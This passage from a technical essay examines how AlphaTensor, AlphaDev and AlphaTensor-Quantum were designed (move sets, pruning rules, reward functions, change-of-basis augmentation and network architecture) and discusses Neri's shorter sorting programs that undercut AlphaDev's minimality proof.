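The designers could also split each move into parts. For a different problem, in arithmetic modulo 17, Fawzi and colleagues had the player choose u, v and w on separate turns. In the largest case, this reduced the number of possible moves from about 10²⁹ to about seven billion per turn, but made games three times as long. The player could still reach the same algorithms.

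### Moves that do the same thing

Many moves in TensorGame are duplicates. Reversing all the signs in two of the three lists leaves the rank-one tensor unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel in every cell. For example, Strassen's sixth product multiplies a₃ − a₁ by b₁ + b₂ and adds the result to c₄. Multiplying a₁ − a₃ by b₁ + b₂ and subtracting the result from c₄ has the same effect. Every move has four equivalent versions, since a player can reverse no lists or any two of the three.

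The network would otherwise have to learn all four versions of a move, and the search would explore each separately. Fawzi and colleagues therefore rewrote every move in the training data in a standard form, in which the first nonzero number in u and the first nonzero number in v are positive. If the network still proposes several versions of a move, the program merges them and adds up their probabilities before putting the move in the search tree. The standard form reduces the number of 4×4 moves from 3.6 × 10³³ to about 9 × 10³² and excludes no algorithm, because F contains the negative of each of its members. Some duplicates remain. For example, if all the numbers in u are 0, 2 or −2 and those in v are 0, 1 or −1, halving u and doubling v gives the same tensor.

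Modulo 2, sign changes produce no duplicates because −1 and 1 are the same number. Modulo 17, each move has 256 equivalent versions. The team used a penalty in this case instead, deducting half a point for each of the lists u and v that was not in standard form.

Reordering the moves also creates duplicates. A player can make the seven moves of Strassen's algorithm in 5,040 different orders, all of which reduce the tensor to zero. When two sequences of moves lead to the same tensor, AlphaTensor's search treats them as one position.

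### Algorithms outside TensorGame

F contains every number in arithmetic modulo 2, but it is a restriction in ordinary arithmetic, where a matrix multiplication algorithm could have 3, ½ or any other number as a coefficient. Fawzi and colleagues say this limitation could lead AlphaTensor to miss efficient algorithms.

AlphaTensor could find some solutions with numbers outside F because it played most of its games in other coordinates (a change of basis). The numbers in a solution belong to F in the game's coordinates, but converting the solution back to the usual coordinates can produce numbers that don't. This is why some of the 4×4 algorithms with 49 multiplications contain −3 and −4. The designers chose only coordinate changes that turn whole numbers into whole numbers, so the solutions still could not contain fractions.

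It is hard to tell how much the restriction to F hurt AlphaTensor's results. For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor never got below 49 multiplications, whereas DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve reached 48 with coefficients outside F. But AlphaTensor might have missed a 48-multiplication scheme even with a larger F, since each extra value greatly increases the number of possible moves. Its record of 47 came in the setting where F was complete, but that setting also had far fewer moves and allowed more terms to cancel. The team tried to adapt the 47-multiplication schemes to ordinary arithmetic by giving each 1 a plus or minus sign. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, proved that no choice of signs worked for any of the schemes they had. Other schemes with 47 multiplications may still exist.

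The form of a move excludes some algorithms whatever F contains. In a footnote, Fawzi and colleagues mention a method by Shmuel Winograd that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications and is much older than AlphaTensor. It relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂,

where the x's come from a row of the first matrix and the y's from a column of the second. The right-hand side has more multiplications, but x₁x₂ is the same for every column and y₁y₂ is the same for every row, so the method computes each of them once and reuses it. Each of the 16 entries of the product needs two multiplications of the mixed kind, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns need two each, which makes another 16.

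A TensorGame move always multiplies a combination of a's by a combination of b's. This rules out (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁), which mixes the two matrices in each factor, and x₁x₂, which multiplies two entries of the same matrix. The restriction is useful because it leaves only algorithms that work on blocks and can therefore be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Winograd's method does not work on blocks because it requires y₂x₂ to equal x₂y₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices.

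### AlphaDev's instructions

The x86 processors in most desktops and servers have hundreds of instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues gave AlphaDev a small subset, mainly moves, compares, conditional moves and jumps. Jumps continue the program from a different point, which matters for routines that accept lists of varying length. The paper's supplement defines programs for a fixed number of items with only the other three kinds. A compare records "less", "equal" or "greater". A conditional move then takes effect on one of four conditions: less, less or equal, greater, or greater or equal.

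These choices keep the number of moves manageable. According to the supplement, a program that sorts three numbers needs three memory locations and four registers. That allows 12 ways to load a number from memory into a register, 12 to write one back and 12 to copy between registers. If compares and conditional moves work only on registers, there are also 12 compares and 48 conditional moves, for a total of 96 instructions. AlphaDev's network can give each instruction its own probability, as AlphaZero does with chess moves, and doesn't need to sample.

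The subset varied by task. AlphaDev's best program for decoding numbers in one of Google's data formats depended on an addition instruction. The supplement's definition of a fixed-length sort includes three kinds of instruction, none of which does arithmetic.

### Six pruning rules

Mankowitz and colleagues then removed some of the remaining moves with six rules, to make the game smaller and the training faster.

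| Rule | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Read memory locations in increasing order | Removes duplicates |
| Start using registers in increasing order | Removes duplicates |
| Do not compare with a memory location or conditionally move to one | Bars illegal code, and perhaps some legal code |
| Read and write each memory location only once | Could exclude good programs |
| Do not use a register before it contains a value | Bars meaningless code |
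| Do not put two compares in a row | Removes wasted instructions |

The rule about registers is the simplest. Registers are interchangeable, so a program that uses four of them has 24 versions that differ only in which register is used for what. The rule fixes the order in which the program starts using registers, so only one of those versions is allowed.

Reading memory in a fixed order removes duplicates because a sorting program must give the same output whatever order its inputs arrive in. If a correct program loads the second number first, swapping the two locations in its load instructions gives another correct program of the same length. This works as long as the program reads every number before it overwrites any.

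AlphaDev does not allow two compare instructions in a row. The second would erase the result of the first, so the first would be wasted. The rule therefore cannot exclude a shortest program.

Mankowitz and colleagues mark two of the rules as barring illegal instructions, but neither matches what an x86 processor disallows. One rule bars using a register that the program has not filled. The processor allows this, although the register holds only what earlier code left there, which is of no use to a program made of moves, compares and conditional moves. The other rule bars comparing two memory locations, the paper's own example of an illegal instruction, and the processor cannot do that. But the rule as worded also seems to forbid comparing a register with a memory location, which the processor can do.

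The limit of one read and one write per location has the weakest justification. It does little harm when there are registers to spare, because reading a number twice takes as many instructions as reading it once and copying it. But a program that runs out of registers has to store intermediate results in memory and read them back later. A program with a loop may also need to read or write the same location on every pass.

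AlphaDev's published programs do not always follow these rules. The supplement lists a 17-instruction program for three numbers that loads the second number first and reads the third number twice. Another listed program, with 20 instructions, has two compares in a row. The team must have relaxed the rules in some runs, or applied them less strictly than their wording suggests. For sorting six to eight numbers, it also restricted conditional moves, which made programs easier to test.

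### The proof that 17 is the minimum

Mankowitz and colleagues report that they "used a brute-force approach to prove" that no program for sorting three numbers is shorter than AlphaDev's 17-instruction program. They put the number of programs at roughly 10³² and say the search took more than three days, even with shortcuts.

The figure of 10³² fits the small instruction set. With 96 possible instructions at each step, there are about 5 × 10³¹ programs of 16 instructions. Running 10³² programs one at a time in three days would mean running 4 × 10²⁶ every second, so the search must have ruled out most of them in large groups. Exhaustive results are feasible at this size, as *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) showed by enumerating all the correct programs for sorting three numbers within its own search space. The AlphaDev paper does not specify the shortcuts in its proof,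 and Google DeepMind's *AlphaDev* code release contains the finished programs and pseudocode for the agent but not the brute-force search.

An independent researcher, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, answered the claim with two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and a loop:

1. Load the first two numbers into registers and put them in order.
2. Compare the larger of the two with the third number, which is still in memory.
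3. If the third number is smaller, swap them and go back to the ordering step.
4. Otherwise, write the two registers back to memory.

Given the input 9, 2, 7, the program orders the first two numbers as 2 and 9, then swaps 9 and 7 because 7 is smaller. It then repeats both comparisons, leaves the order unchanged, and stops with 2, 7, 9. The program is short because the same ordering code runs twice. The processor carries out 10 instructions if the third number is at least as large as the other two and 20 otherwise, so a shorter program does not always carry out fewer instructions.

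The loop needs two jumps, one backwards, which the supplement's definition of a fixed-length sort does not include. It also compares a register with a memory location, and it reads the third number's location more than once if it swaps.

A defender of the proof could reply that it was only ever about programs without branches. Neri considers this reading and offers a program with 15 instructions and no jumps. It loads the three numbers, a, b and c, and makes three comparisons: whether b < a, whether c < b and whether c < a. It combines the answers into a single number,

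i = −4·[b < a] + 2·[c < b] + [c < a],

where each bracket is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. There are eight possible values of i, from −4 to 3. The program uses i to look up, in a table of 24 small numbers, where each of a, b and c should go. With the input 9, 2, 7, the first and third comparisons are true, so i is −3. The entries for −3 send a to the third place, b to the first and c to the second.

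This program needs several things that AlphaDev's sorting programs did not have. Two arithmetic instructions, subtract with borrow and add with carry, turn the results of comparisons into a number. Other instructions read from and write to addresses that the program calculates as it runs, whereas every instruction in AlphaDev's sorts uses fixed locations. The table contains the correct arrangement for every possible order of the inputs, but it adds nothing to the instruction count because it is data. To get the first term of i, the program subtracts a register it has not filled from itself, which gives zero whatever the register contained, and then subtracts the result of the comparison.

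As printed, the 15-instruction program would place −1 after 5, because it uses the carry bit to compare numbers as if they had no sign. It still works as a counterexample for non-negative numbers, and the test sequences in the AlphaDev supplement contain only positive whole numbers.

Moves, compares and conditional moves alone are enough to beat 17 instructions if they can take a number directly from memory, as x86 allows. The program loads the first number into two registers and compares it with the second number in memory. One conditional move then copies the second number into the first register if it is smaller, and another copies it into the second register if it is larger. This orders two numbers in five instructions, instead of the six needed to load both and apply a comparator. The next comparator can use the third number straight from memory, which saves a load. The three comparators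 take 5, 4 and 4 instructions, and writing the results back takes three more, for a total of 16. The program has no jumps, arithmetic or table, but it reads each of the three numbers more than once.

A brute-force proof shows only that every program in a certain set fails, so its conclusion may not hold for a larger set. These counterexamples show that the claim that no shorter program exists for sorting three numbers is false for x86 processors. They don't refute the narrower claim that 17 instructions is the minimum for programs without jumps that load each number once and then compare and rearrange values only in registers. If that narrower claim is right, AlphaDev found the shortest program possible under the rules of its game.

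### A longer program that runs faster

Neri also timed a third program against AlphaDev's, an ordinary C++ routine that applies three comparators one after another. He claims no originality for it. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program. His benchmark measures the total time each routine takes to sort 32,768 cases drawn at random from the 13 possible orderings of three numbers, counting ties. He subtracted the time spent reading through the list of cases, then divided AlphaDev's time by that of the C++ routine.

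| Machine | Clang compiler | GCC compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Intel i7-10510U | 1.18 | 1.29 |

AlphaDev's program took between 6 and 29 per cent longer than the C++ routine. The two online figures come from single runs, and the comparison may favour the C++ routine. Neri ran AlphaDev's program as a block of assembly code, which a compiler has to leave unchanged, while the compiler could arrange the C++ routine to suit the code around it. He published no timings for the programs with 14 and 15 instructions.

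AlphaDev could have written the same 18-instruction program, which uses only moves, compares and conditional moves, so missing instructions cannot explain this result. For routines of fixed length, however, AlphaDev's score depended on the number of instructions.

### What a learner gets from its move set

TensorGame's moves guarantee that every game ending at the zero tensor gives a correct matrix multiplication algorithm that also works on block matrices, so AlphaTensor never has to learn what makes an algorithm valid or reusable. This guarantee is structural knowledge, since it comes from the connection between algorithms and tensors. The moves in AlphaDev's AssemblyGame guarantee much less, because most sequences of legal instructions do not sort anything.

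The selection of instructions for AssemblyGame is closer to solution knowledge. The human benchmarks for sorting three, four and five numbers consist entirely of moves, compares and conditional moves. Someone who knew x86 but had never seen a sorting network would have had less reason to leave out addition or table lookups. Mankowitz and colleagues do not explain how they chose the subset, but it meant that AlphaDev started its search among programs of the same type as the best human ones. The program it found for three numbers differs from the standard network by one missing move instruction. The game excluded other approaches, such as the one in mimicry's *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*, which works out where all the numbers should go and then rearranges them together, using instructions that act on several numbers at once.

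The restriction may still have been sensible. A larger instruction set would have made every search slower, and AlphaDev might still not have found a lookup table like Neri's. Neither team reports an experiment that varied the allowed moves while keeping the task the same, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Comparing AlphaDev with AlphaDev-S does not measure it, because both used the same instructions and pruning rules.

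A learner cannot find out from its own games that its move set is too small, because its rewards compare only games it has played, and none of those contains a missing move. A perfect player of AssemblyGame under the strict rules would settle on 17 instructions. It took a person who knew the rest of the x86 instruction set to see that 17 was a limit of the game. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that a future version of AlphaTensor could search for F. The agent would then learn F, which people now choose, although someone would still have to decide which numbers it could try.

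## The cost functions and what they rewarded

The reward determines which algorithms an agent learns to produce, out of those it can reach with the allowed moves. In TensorGame, the player loses one point per move, so reducing the tensor to zero in R moves gives a score of −R.

The further penalty for a failed game is an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor. Fawzi and colleagues calculate this bound by cutting the tensor into matrices, called slices, and adding up their ranks. For 2×2 matrices there are four slices, one for each entry of the product. The slice for c₁ is a 4×4 matrix with a row for each a and a column for each b, and its nonzero cells show which products aᵢbⱼ go into c₁.

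The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices, each a column multiplied by a row, that add up to it. A computer can find it quickly, unlike the rank of a tensor. Ignoring the limits on coefficients, each of those rank-one matrices corresponds to a TensorGame move that changes only one slice, so the bound is the number of moves it would take to reduce the tensor to zero one slice at a time. The true minimum can be lower because a single move can help reduce several slices to zero.

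A failed game thus gets the score it would have had if finished by this slow method. Fawzi and colleagues included the penalty so that an agent could never gain by running out of moves. The penalty matters mainly early in training, since an agent that always finishes within the move limit never incurs it.

### Strassen's opening move

At the start of the 2×2 game, each slice contains two ones in different rows and columns, so each has rank 2 and the bound is 8. Strassen's first product has u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1). Its rank-one tensor has ones in eight cells, those whose three coordinates are all either 1 or 4. Subtracting it clears the ones at (1, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 4) but puts −1 in six cells that were zero, so the number of nonzero cells rises from 8 to 12. The slices for c₂ and c₃ stay the same, while the slice for c₁ becomes:

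| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The three nonzero rows are linearly independent, so this slice now has rank 3, as does the slice for c₄. The bound is now 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10, and slicing the tensor in either of the other two directions gives the same total. By this measure the player is further from finishing than before, even though Strassen's other six products will finish the game.

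The schoolbook opening, which removes a single 1, leaves a bound of 7, three lower than Strassen's. But this position also needs exactly six more moves. Fawzi and colleagues use the same tensor, the 2×2 tensor with one of its ones replaced by zero, in their border-rank experiment and give its rank as 6. The two openings are equally good, but the schoolbook one scores far better under the bound.

The next table shows both games through to the end, with Strassen's products in order from m₁ to m₇ and one slice for each entry of the matrix product.

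| Moves played | Bound in Strassen's game | Moves Strassen's game still needs | Bound in the schoolbook game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Strassen's game looks worse by the bound for the first three moves and equal after the fourth. A player relying on the bound would have to look five moves ahead to see any advantage, and even this smallest game has more than 10⁴¹ five-move sequences.

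AlphaTensor avoids the problem because its tree search relies on the network's value estimate, not the bound, to choose moves. The bound only affects the scores of failed games. After training on enough finished games, the network can learn to rate the position after Strassen's first move at about −6, regardless of the bound.

### Judging a position by its best outcomes

AlphaZero's value estimate is an average over the ways a game might go, while AlphaTensor's is deliberately optimistic. AlphaTensor's network predicts eight evenly spaced quantiles of the return, from the worst likely outcomes to the best, and the search uses the average of the top three.

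Suppose position A always leads to 50 more moves, while position B leads to 60 more moves five times in eight and 47 more the other three. A has the better ordinary average, at −50 against about −55, but B has the better AlphaTensor estimate, at −47 against −50. Fawzi and colleagues call this estimate a risk-seeking value. Their justification is that TensorGame involves no chance, so a player can always repeat a good sequence of moves, and that they wanted the best algorithm they could get, however poor the typical game was.

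When the team replaced the quantiles with probabilities for fixed categories of return, the best 4×4 algorithm had 52 multiplications instead of 49. This shows that the form of the value estimate matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of optimism. The optimism contains no information about matrices and would suit any search in which moves are deterministic and only the best result counts.

### Rewarding speed on real hardware

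The standard reward depends only on how many multiplications an algorithm uses, so AlphaTensor's 4×4 algorithms with 49 multiplications vary a great deal in other respects. The number of nonzero coefficients, which affects how many additions an algorithm needs, ranges from 455 to 636. One measure of how much rounding errors can grow ranges from 136 to 1,046, compared with 144 for Strassen's two-level algorithm.

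In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues rewarded speed as well. They looked for 4×4 algorithms that would multiply matrices of size 8,192 quickly when applied once, to blocks of size 2,048. At the end of each successful game, the player received the usual score plus

5 × (baseline's time ÷ candidate's time − 0.8),

with Strassen's two-level algorithm as the baseline. A candidate that matches the baseline earns one extra point. If the baseline takes 10 per cent longer than the candidate, the bonus rises to 1.5. A candidate that takes 25 per cent longer than the baseline earns nothing, and a slower one loses points. Since an extra multiplication still costs a point, it is worth making only if it raises the ratio of times by more than 0.2.

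The team left the speed bonus off until late in training, when AlphaTensor was already finding algorithms with few multiplications, because earlier candidates had too many to be fast. Timing algorithms was slow, so the designers added two network outputs that predicted the bonus, and the search used these predictions instead of running every algorithm it considered. They also gave the network a list of all the moves played so far, because speed depends on the whole algorithm and the remaining tensor does not show which moves led to it.

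Timing was noisy. Repeated measurements of one algorithm's advantage over the baseline ranged from 4 to 11.6 per cent, mainly because the graphics processor changed its clock speed. The researchers therefore timed the baseline immediately after the candidate, when the clock speed was likely to be similar, and calculated the ratio of the two times. They did this four times and used the median ratio. They timed the most promising algorithms on up to 17 machines.

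The baseline serves as a unit of measurement. A different baseline would multiply every ratio by the same constant, which the designers could cancel by adjusting the 5 and the 0.8. The baseline does not put a known solution into the reward, because the player receives only a number and could not reconstruct Strassen's products from it.

The algorithms from this experiment use as many multiplications as Strassen's two-level algorithm and more additions, but run faster. On a TPU, Google's own chip for machine learning, AlphaTensor's algorithm was 10.3 per cent faster than the standard method on matrices of size 8,192, and Strassen's was 6.6 per cent faster. Fawzi and colleagues explain that the compiler could merge the new algorithms' operations more efficiently. Nobody had to know in advance which operations would merge well, because the measurements supplied that information. An algorithm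 designed for one chip did less well on another.

### AlphaDev's two goals

AssemblyGame rewards both correctness and speed. The correctness score changes as the program grows and gives partial credit. Daniel Mankowitz told The Next Web (2023) that the team penalised mistakes and rewarded the agent as it sorted more of the test sequences.

Partial credit means a program that puts the smallest number in the right place can score better than one that does nothing useful. Without it, the agent would have had almost nothing to learn from at first, because random programs almost never sort anything.

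To reward speed, Mankowitz and colleagues used either a length reward or a latency reward, depending on the task. The length reward falls as the program grows, and the latency reward depends on how long the program takes to run. Google DeepMind's code release describes the total reward as a combination of correctness and latency. If speed counted for too much, the agent would do best by producing an empty program, which is the shortest and fastest but sorts nothing. The hyperparameter tables in the paper's supplement describe AlphaDev's network but do not give the relative weight of correctness and speed.

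When the team rewarded measured latency, it gave the network two value outputs, one to predict correctness and one to predict latency. The team trained the latency output on measured program times. Using two outputs worked substantially better than using one. It also saved time, because the search could use the predicted latency and the system had to time fewer than 20 of every million programs it generated.

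For each timing, the system takes 1,000 measurements of how long the program needs to sort 10,000 random inputs. It keeps the fifth percentile, meaning that only 5% of the measurements are faster. Mankowitz and colleagues assume that most disturbances, such as another program interrupting, can slow a program down but not speed it up, so the faster measurements are closer to its true speed. They used ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparisons.

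### When shorter stops meaning faster

Counting instructions is much easier than timing them, so the length reward is attractive wherever shorter programs are reliably faster. To find out where this held, Mankowitz and colleagues used AlphaDev-S, which searches by making random changes, to generate correct programs of various lengths. They then timed the programs and calculated the correlation between length and latency. A correlation of 1 means that latency rises with length in a straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means that longer programs tend to be faster. VarSort4 is the routine for lists of up to four numbers, and the other names follow the same pattern.

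| Task | Correlation of length with latency |
|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 1.00 |
| Sort 4 | 1.00 |
| Sort 5 | 0.98 |
| VarSort3 | 0.65 |
| VarSort4 | −0.02 |
| VarSort5 | −0.68 |

The routines for a fixed number of items have no branches, so each extra instruction takes extra time. The VarSort routines branch according to the length of the list, so the processor skips part of the program on each run, and the program's total length doesn't measure how much work the processor does. For VarSort5, an agent that minimised length would have moved towards slower programs.

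The designers therefore switched to measured latency for these tasks. When the team rewarded length, AlphaDev's VarSort4 and VarSort5 programs were about 45 per cent shorter than the human benchmarks. When the team rewarded latency, the programs AlphaDev found ran about 5 and 6 per cent faster. Google DeepMind's code release contains VarSort programs with 25, 57 and 80 instructions, while the shortest ones AlphaDev found have 21, 37 and 63.

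The contrast between program length and speed was sharpest in a competitive programming problem. The human solution had 13 instructions and AlphaDev's had 29, but AlphaDev's took about 12 per cent less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. The length reward would have penalised each of the 16 extra instructions.

Even the correlation of 1.00 for three numbers holds only for the kind of program in the sample, since Neri timed an 18-instruction program that was faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction one. Speed also depends on the order of the instructions and how they fit into the surrounding code, and an instruction count measures neither.

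### Question or hint

One can argue that a cost function only defines the problem. Any search for a good algorithm needs a definition of "good", and a penalty of one point per multiplication contains no information about how to use fewer. The same is true of a reward based on measured running time. On this view, the rewards are task knowledge, as legitimate as the rules of chess, and they give no reason to qualify the phrase "from scratch".

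But both rewards contain parts that the question does not require. A part serves only to guide the learner if removing it would not change which correct algorithm scores highest. AlphaTensor's slice penalty meets this test because it applies only to games that produce no algorithm. AlphaDev's partial credit also meets it, provided that the reward for full correctness is larger than the reward for any saving in speed.

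In AlphaTensor's experiment with arithmetic modulo 17, the player received half-point penalties for lists that were not in standard form and lost 1/64 of a point for each pair of consecutive moves that were out of a fixed order. These deductions only steered the player towards one of many equivalent descriptions of the same algorithm, without ruling out any algorithm.

Other parts of the rewards guide the agent's learning but also change what it optimizes. In a footnote about the hardware experiment, Fawzi and colleagues say that rewarding speed alone might be enough in theory, but that also rewarding a low number of multiplications helps the agent learn. The combined score can therefore rank a slower algorithm first. For example, an algorithm with 50 multiplications and a ratio of 1.1 is faster than one with 49 multiplications and a ratio of 1.0, but scores half a point less. Rewarding length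 instead of latency carries the same risk.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs, and its users supply the scoring. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* advises them to add a finer measure of progress to separate candidates that would otherwise tie. It warns that if this measure has the wrong weight, the system will optimise it at the expense of the real goal. In its example, a game-playing program earns one point for each match won and a fraction of a point for scoring within matches, so an extra win always counts for more than extra scoring. AlphaTensor's slice penalty follows the same principle, since any finished game outscores any failed one.

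AlphaDev includes correctness in its reward. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* instead recommends treating correctness as a pass-or-fail condition outside the reward, so that a wrong program fails however fast it is. That is practical for a system that edits complete programs, but AlphaDev builds a program one instruction at a time, and nearly everything it scores is unfinished and wrong. *SuperCoder* (2025), which trains language models to speed up assembly code, also includes correctness in the reward, along with speed relative to a standard compiler.

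The hints in AlphaTensor's and AlphaDev's rewards contain only structural knowledge, but the systems might not have learned without them. Fawzi and colleagues list no ablation that removes AlphaTensor's slice penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

### AlphaTensor-Quantum and its gadgets

The reward in a later version of AlphaTensor contains more of the answer. In *Quantum circuit optimization with AlphaTensor*, Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025) adapted the system to simplify programs for quantum computers. These programs, called circuits, are sequences of operations (gates) on quantum bits (qubits). The aim is to use as few T gates as possible, because on machines that correct their own errors, a T gate takes about a hundred times the resources of a common two-qubit gate.

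The T gates, the resource-intensive part of a circuit, together correspond to a symmetric tensor of zeros and ones. Each T gate corresponds to a rank-one tensor made by using a single list u in all three positions. AlphaTensor-Quantum therefore plays a version of TensorGame in which each move is one list and carries a one-point penalty.

People had already found constructions, known as gadgets, that use extra qubits to carry out certain groups of T gates more efficiently. The Toffoli gate needs at least seven T gates without extra qubits, but a gadget reduces this to the equivalent of two. Another gadget reduces the CS gate from three T gates to the equivalent of two. In the game, three lists complete a CS gate if one of them is the sum of the other two. Seven lists complete a Toffoli gate if they are three independent lists and all the sums that can be made from them.

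After each move, the game checks whether the latest moves complete either pattern and adjusts the reward if they do. Each of the first six moves of a Toffoli gate loses a point and the seventh gains four, so the group loses two points instead of seven. The third move of a CS gate carries no penalty. Ruiz and colleagues write that the agent received no other information about gadgets and learned from the data when to use them.

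The effect on the number of T gates was large. With gadgets, each count includes the equivalent cost of the gadgets used.

| Circuit | Best earlier method, no gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | Original circuit, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barenco Toff₃ (a small controlled gate) | 13 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 8-bit adder | 129 | 139 | 114 | 94 |
| Multiplication in a finite field of 2¹⁰ elements | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |

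A defender could say that this reward, too, only defines the problem. If a machine can carry out those seven gates with the resources of two, then counting them as seven would make the agent minimise the wrong quantity. The agent also had to find for itself where the patterns would fit.

The cost function's list of reduced penalties exists only because people had already invented the gadgets, so it encodes knowledge about solutions. The list also limits what the agent can find. It has two entries, so an agent that found a pattern some undiscovered gadget could implement more efficiently would still receive the full penalty.

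A reward can guide the learner only after the learner has found something that earns it. In *Reusability Report*, Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) ran the released code on three small circuits with far less computing power than DeepMind had used. Without gadgets, they reproduced all three published results. With gadgets, they matched the published result of 2 on one circuit but reached only 12 on the other two, where Ruiz and colleagues had reported 4. Doubling two training settings lowered those results to 8 and 10, so limited computing power was probably part of the reason for the gap.

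Zen and colleagues then trained agents on random circuits and tested them on the same three. An agent trained only by reinforcement learning ended with 7, 15 and 13 T gates, about what one would expect without gadgets. An agent trained only on synthetic demonstrations reached 2, 4 and 4, matching every published result, although combining the two methods gave the best average on random circuits. An agent receives the Toffoli bonus only on the seventh move, so it has to complete the whole pattern by chance before it can learn that the pattern earns a bonus. Demonstrations that contained gadgets would have shown it the pattern directly, but Zen and colleagues do not say whether theirs did.

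## Symmetries, network design and synthetic demonstrations

A tensor's rank stays the same in every coordinate system, even though its entries can look completely different. AlphaTensor's designers built this and several similar facts into the system's training and network design. They also generated five million solved problems for the network to imitate. None of this changed an algorithm's score, and only the changes of coordinates widened the range of algorithms the agent could reach. But the results were much worse when the designers left parts of it out.

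### One problem in 100,000 coordinate systems

If a tensor decomposes into R rank-one terms, multiplying every vector in those terms by the same invertible matrix A gives an R-term decomposition of another tensor. Multiplying by the inverse of A reverses this. The two tensors therefore have the same rank, and a player who finds a short solution for one can convert it into an equally short solution for the other.

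Before training, Fawzi and colleagues typically generated 100,000 random matrices of this kind. At the start of each game, the program picked one and used it to rewrite the tensor in new coordinates. Only about one game in 400 used the original coordinates. A good decomposition in any coordinate system converts into an ordinary algorithm, so the agent did not have to succeed in all of them. Changing the coordinates between games also forced the agent to explore.

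The most general change of basis uses a separate matrix for each of u, v and w. The designers used the same matrix for all three because this had worked better in early experiments. They also required the matrix to have a determinant of 1 or −1, so that its inverse would contain only whole numbers. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), for example, has determinant 2, and its inverse would introduce halves. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has determinant 1, and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). If the agent plays the list (2, −1) in the new coordinates, this inverse turns it into (3, −1), so a 3 can appear in an algorithm even though the largest number in F is 2.

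The program makes each matrix by multiplying two triangular matrices. Their diagonals contain only 1 and −1, so the determinant of the product is always 1 or −1. Each of the other free entries has a 98.5 per cent probability of being zero. For 4×4 multiplication, the two triangular matrices have 240 of these entries in total, and on average fewer than four are nonzero. Most of the new coordinate systems are therefore close to the original, and about one in 40 differs from it only in signs.

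Fawzi and colleagues adjusted their use of bases to the task. They used 300,000 bases for arithmetic modulo 17 and 10,000 for border rank. When they rewarded speed on real hardware, they timed only algorithms from games played in the original basis, because other bases did not help.

A change of basis preserves the rank of any tensor, not just those that represent matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication also has symmetries of its own. If P is an invertible matrix, then (XP)(P⁻¹Y) equals XY, so inserting P and its inverse turns one algorithm for multiplying X by Y into another with the same number of multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues describe using these symmetries only after the search, to show that at least 14,235 of AlphaTensor's 49-multiplication algorithms were not equivalent to one another.

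### Signed permutations and reordered games

A signed permutation is a change of basis that reorders the coordinates and reverses some of their signs. AlphaTensor applies one to the tensor whenever the tree search reaches a new position, gives the result to the network and translates the proposed moves back to the original basis. It also applies signed permutations to the training examples. AlphaGo Zero did much the same with rotations and reflections of the Go board.

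With 16 coordinates there are more than 10¹⁸ signed permutations. The designers drew 100 at random at the start of each experiment and used only those. Fawzi and colleagues explain that any change of basis would work, but that signed permutations take less computation. Signed permutations also keep every move legal, because a number between −2 and 2 stays in F when its sign or position changes.

After each finished game, the program also makes an extra training example by swapping a randomly chosen move with the last one. This works because the order of moves does not matter. Suppose the agent has played Strassen's seven products in order, and the program swaps the third with the seventh. The reordered game still ends at zero, but the positions after the third, fourth, fifth and sixth moves are new. This gives the network four more positions with known solutions, without further search.

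### A network for tensors

For 5×5 matrices, the board is a cube with 25 cells along each edge, 15,625 in all. AlphaTensor's network first converts it into three square grids, one for each pair of directions. In the grid for a's and b's, the cell for a₂ and b₃ starts with the 25 numbers that show where the product a₂b₃ still has to be added. The other two grids pair c's with a's and b's with c's.

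The network then passes information between the grids by attention, an operation in which each item in a set updates itself using the items most relevant to it. The designers restricted which cells could attend to each other. In one stage, the network takes the two grids that involve a's and, for each a, lets all the cells that involve it exchange information. It does the same for the b's and the c's, and repeats the whole process eight times. Attention among all 1,875 cells in the three grids would involve about 3.5 million pairs, while a round of the restricted version involves 187,500. Fawzi and colleagues report that their design was more efficient than ordinary attention and gave better results, but they do not say by how much.

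Attention treats the cells as an unordered set, so the order of a grid's rows and columns makes no difference. Fawzi and colleagues chose this property because reordering the slices of a tensor leaves its rank unchanged. AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network would have suited the problem less well because it detects patterns among neighbouring points, and neighbouring cells in a tensor have no special relationship.

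The network still depends partly on order. According to the pseudocode in the supplement, each cell's 25 initial numbers enter the network in a fixed order. Reordering the c's therefore changes the input to the a–b grid, which may be one reason why training on signed permutations still helped.

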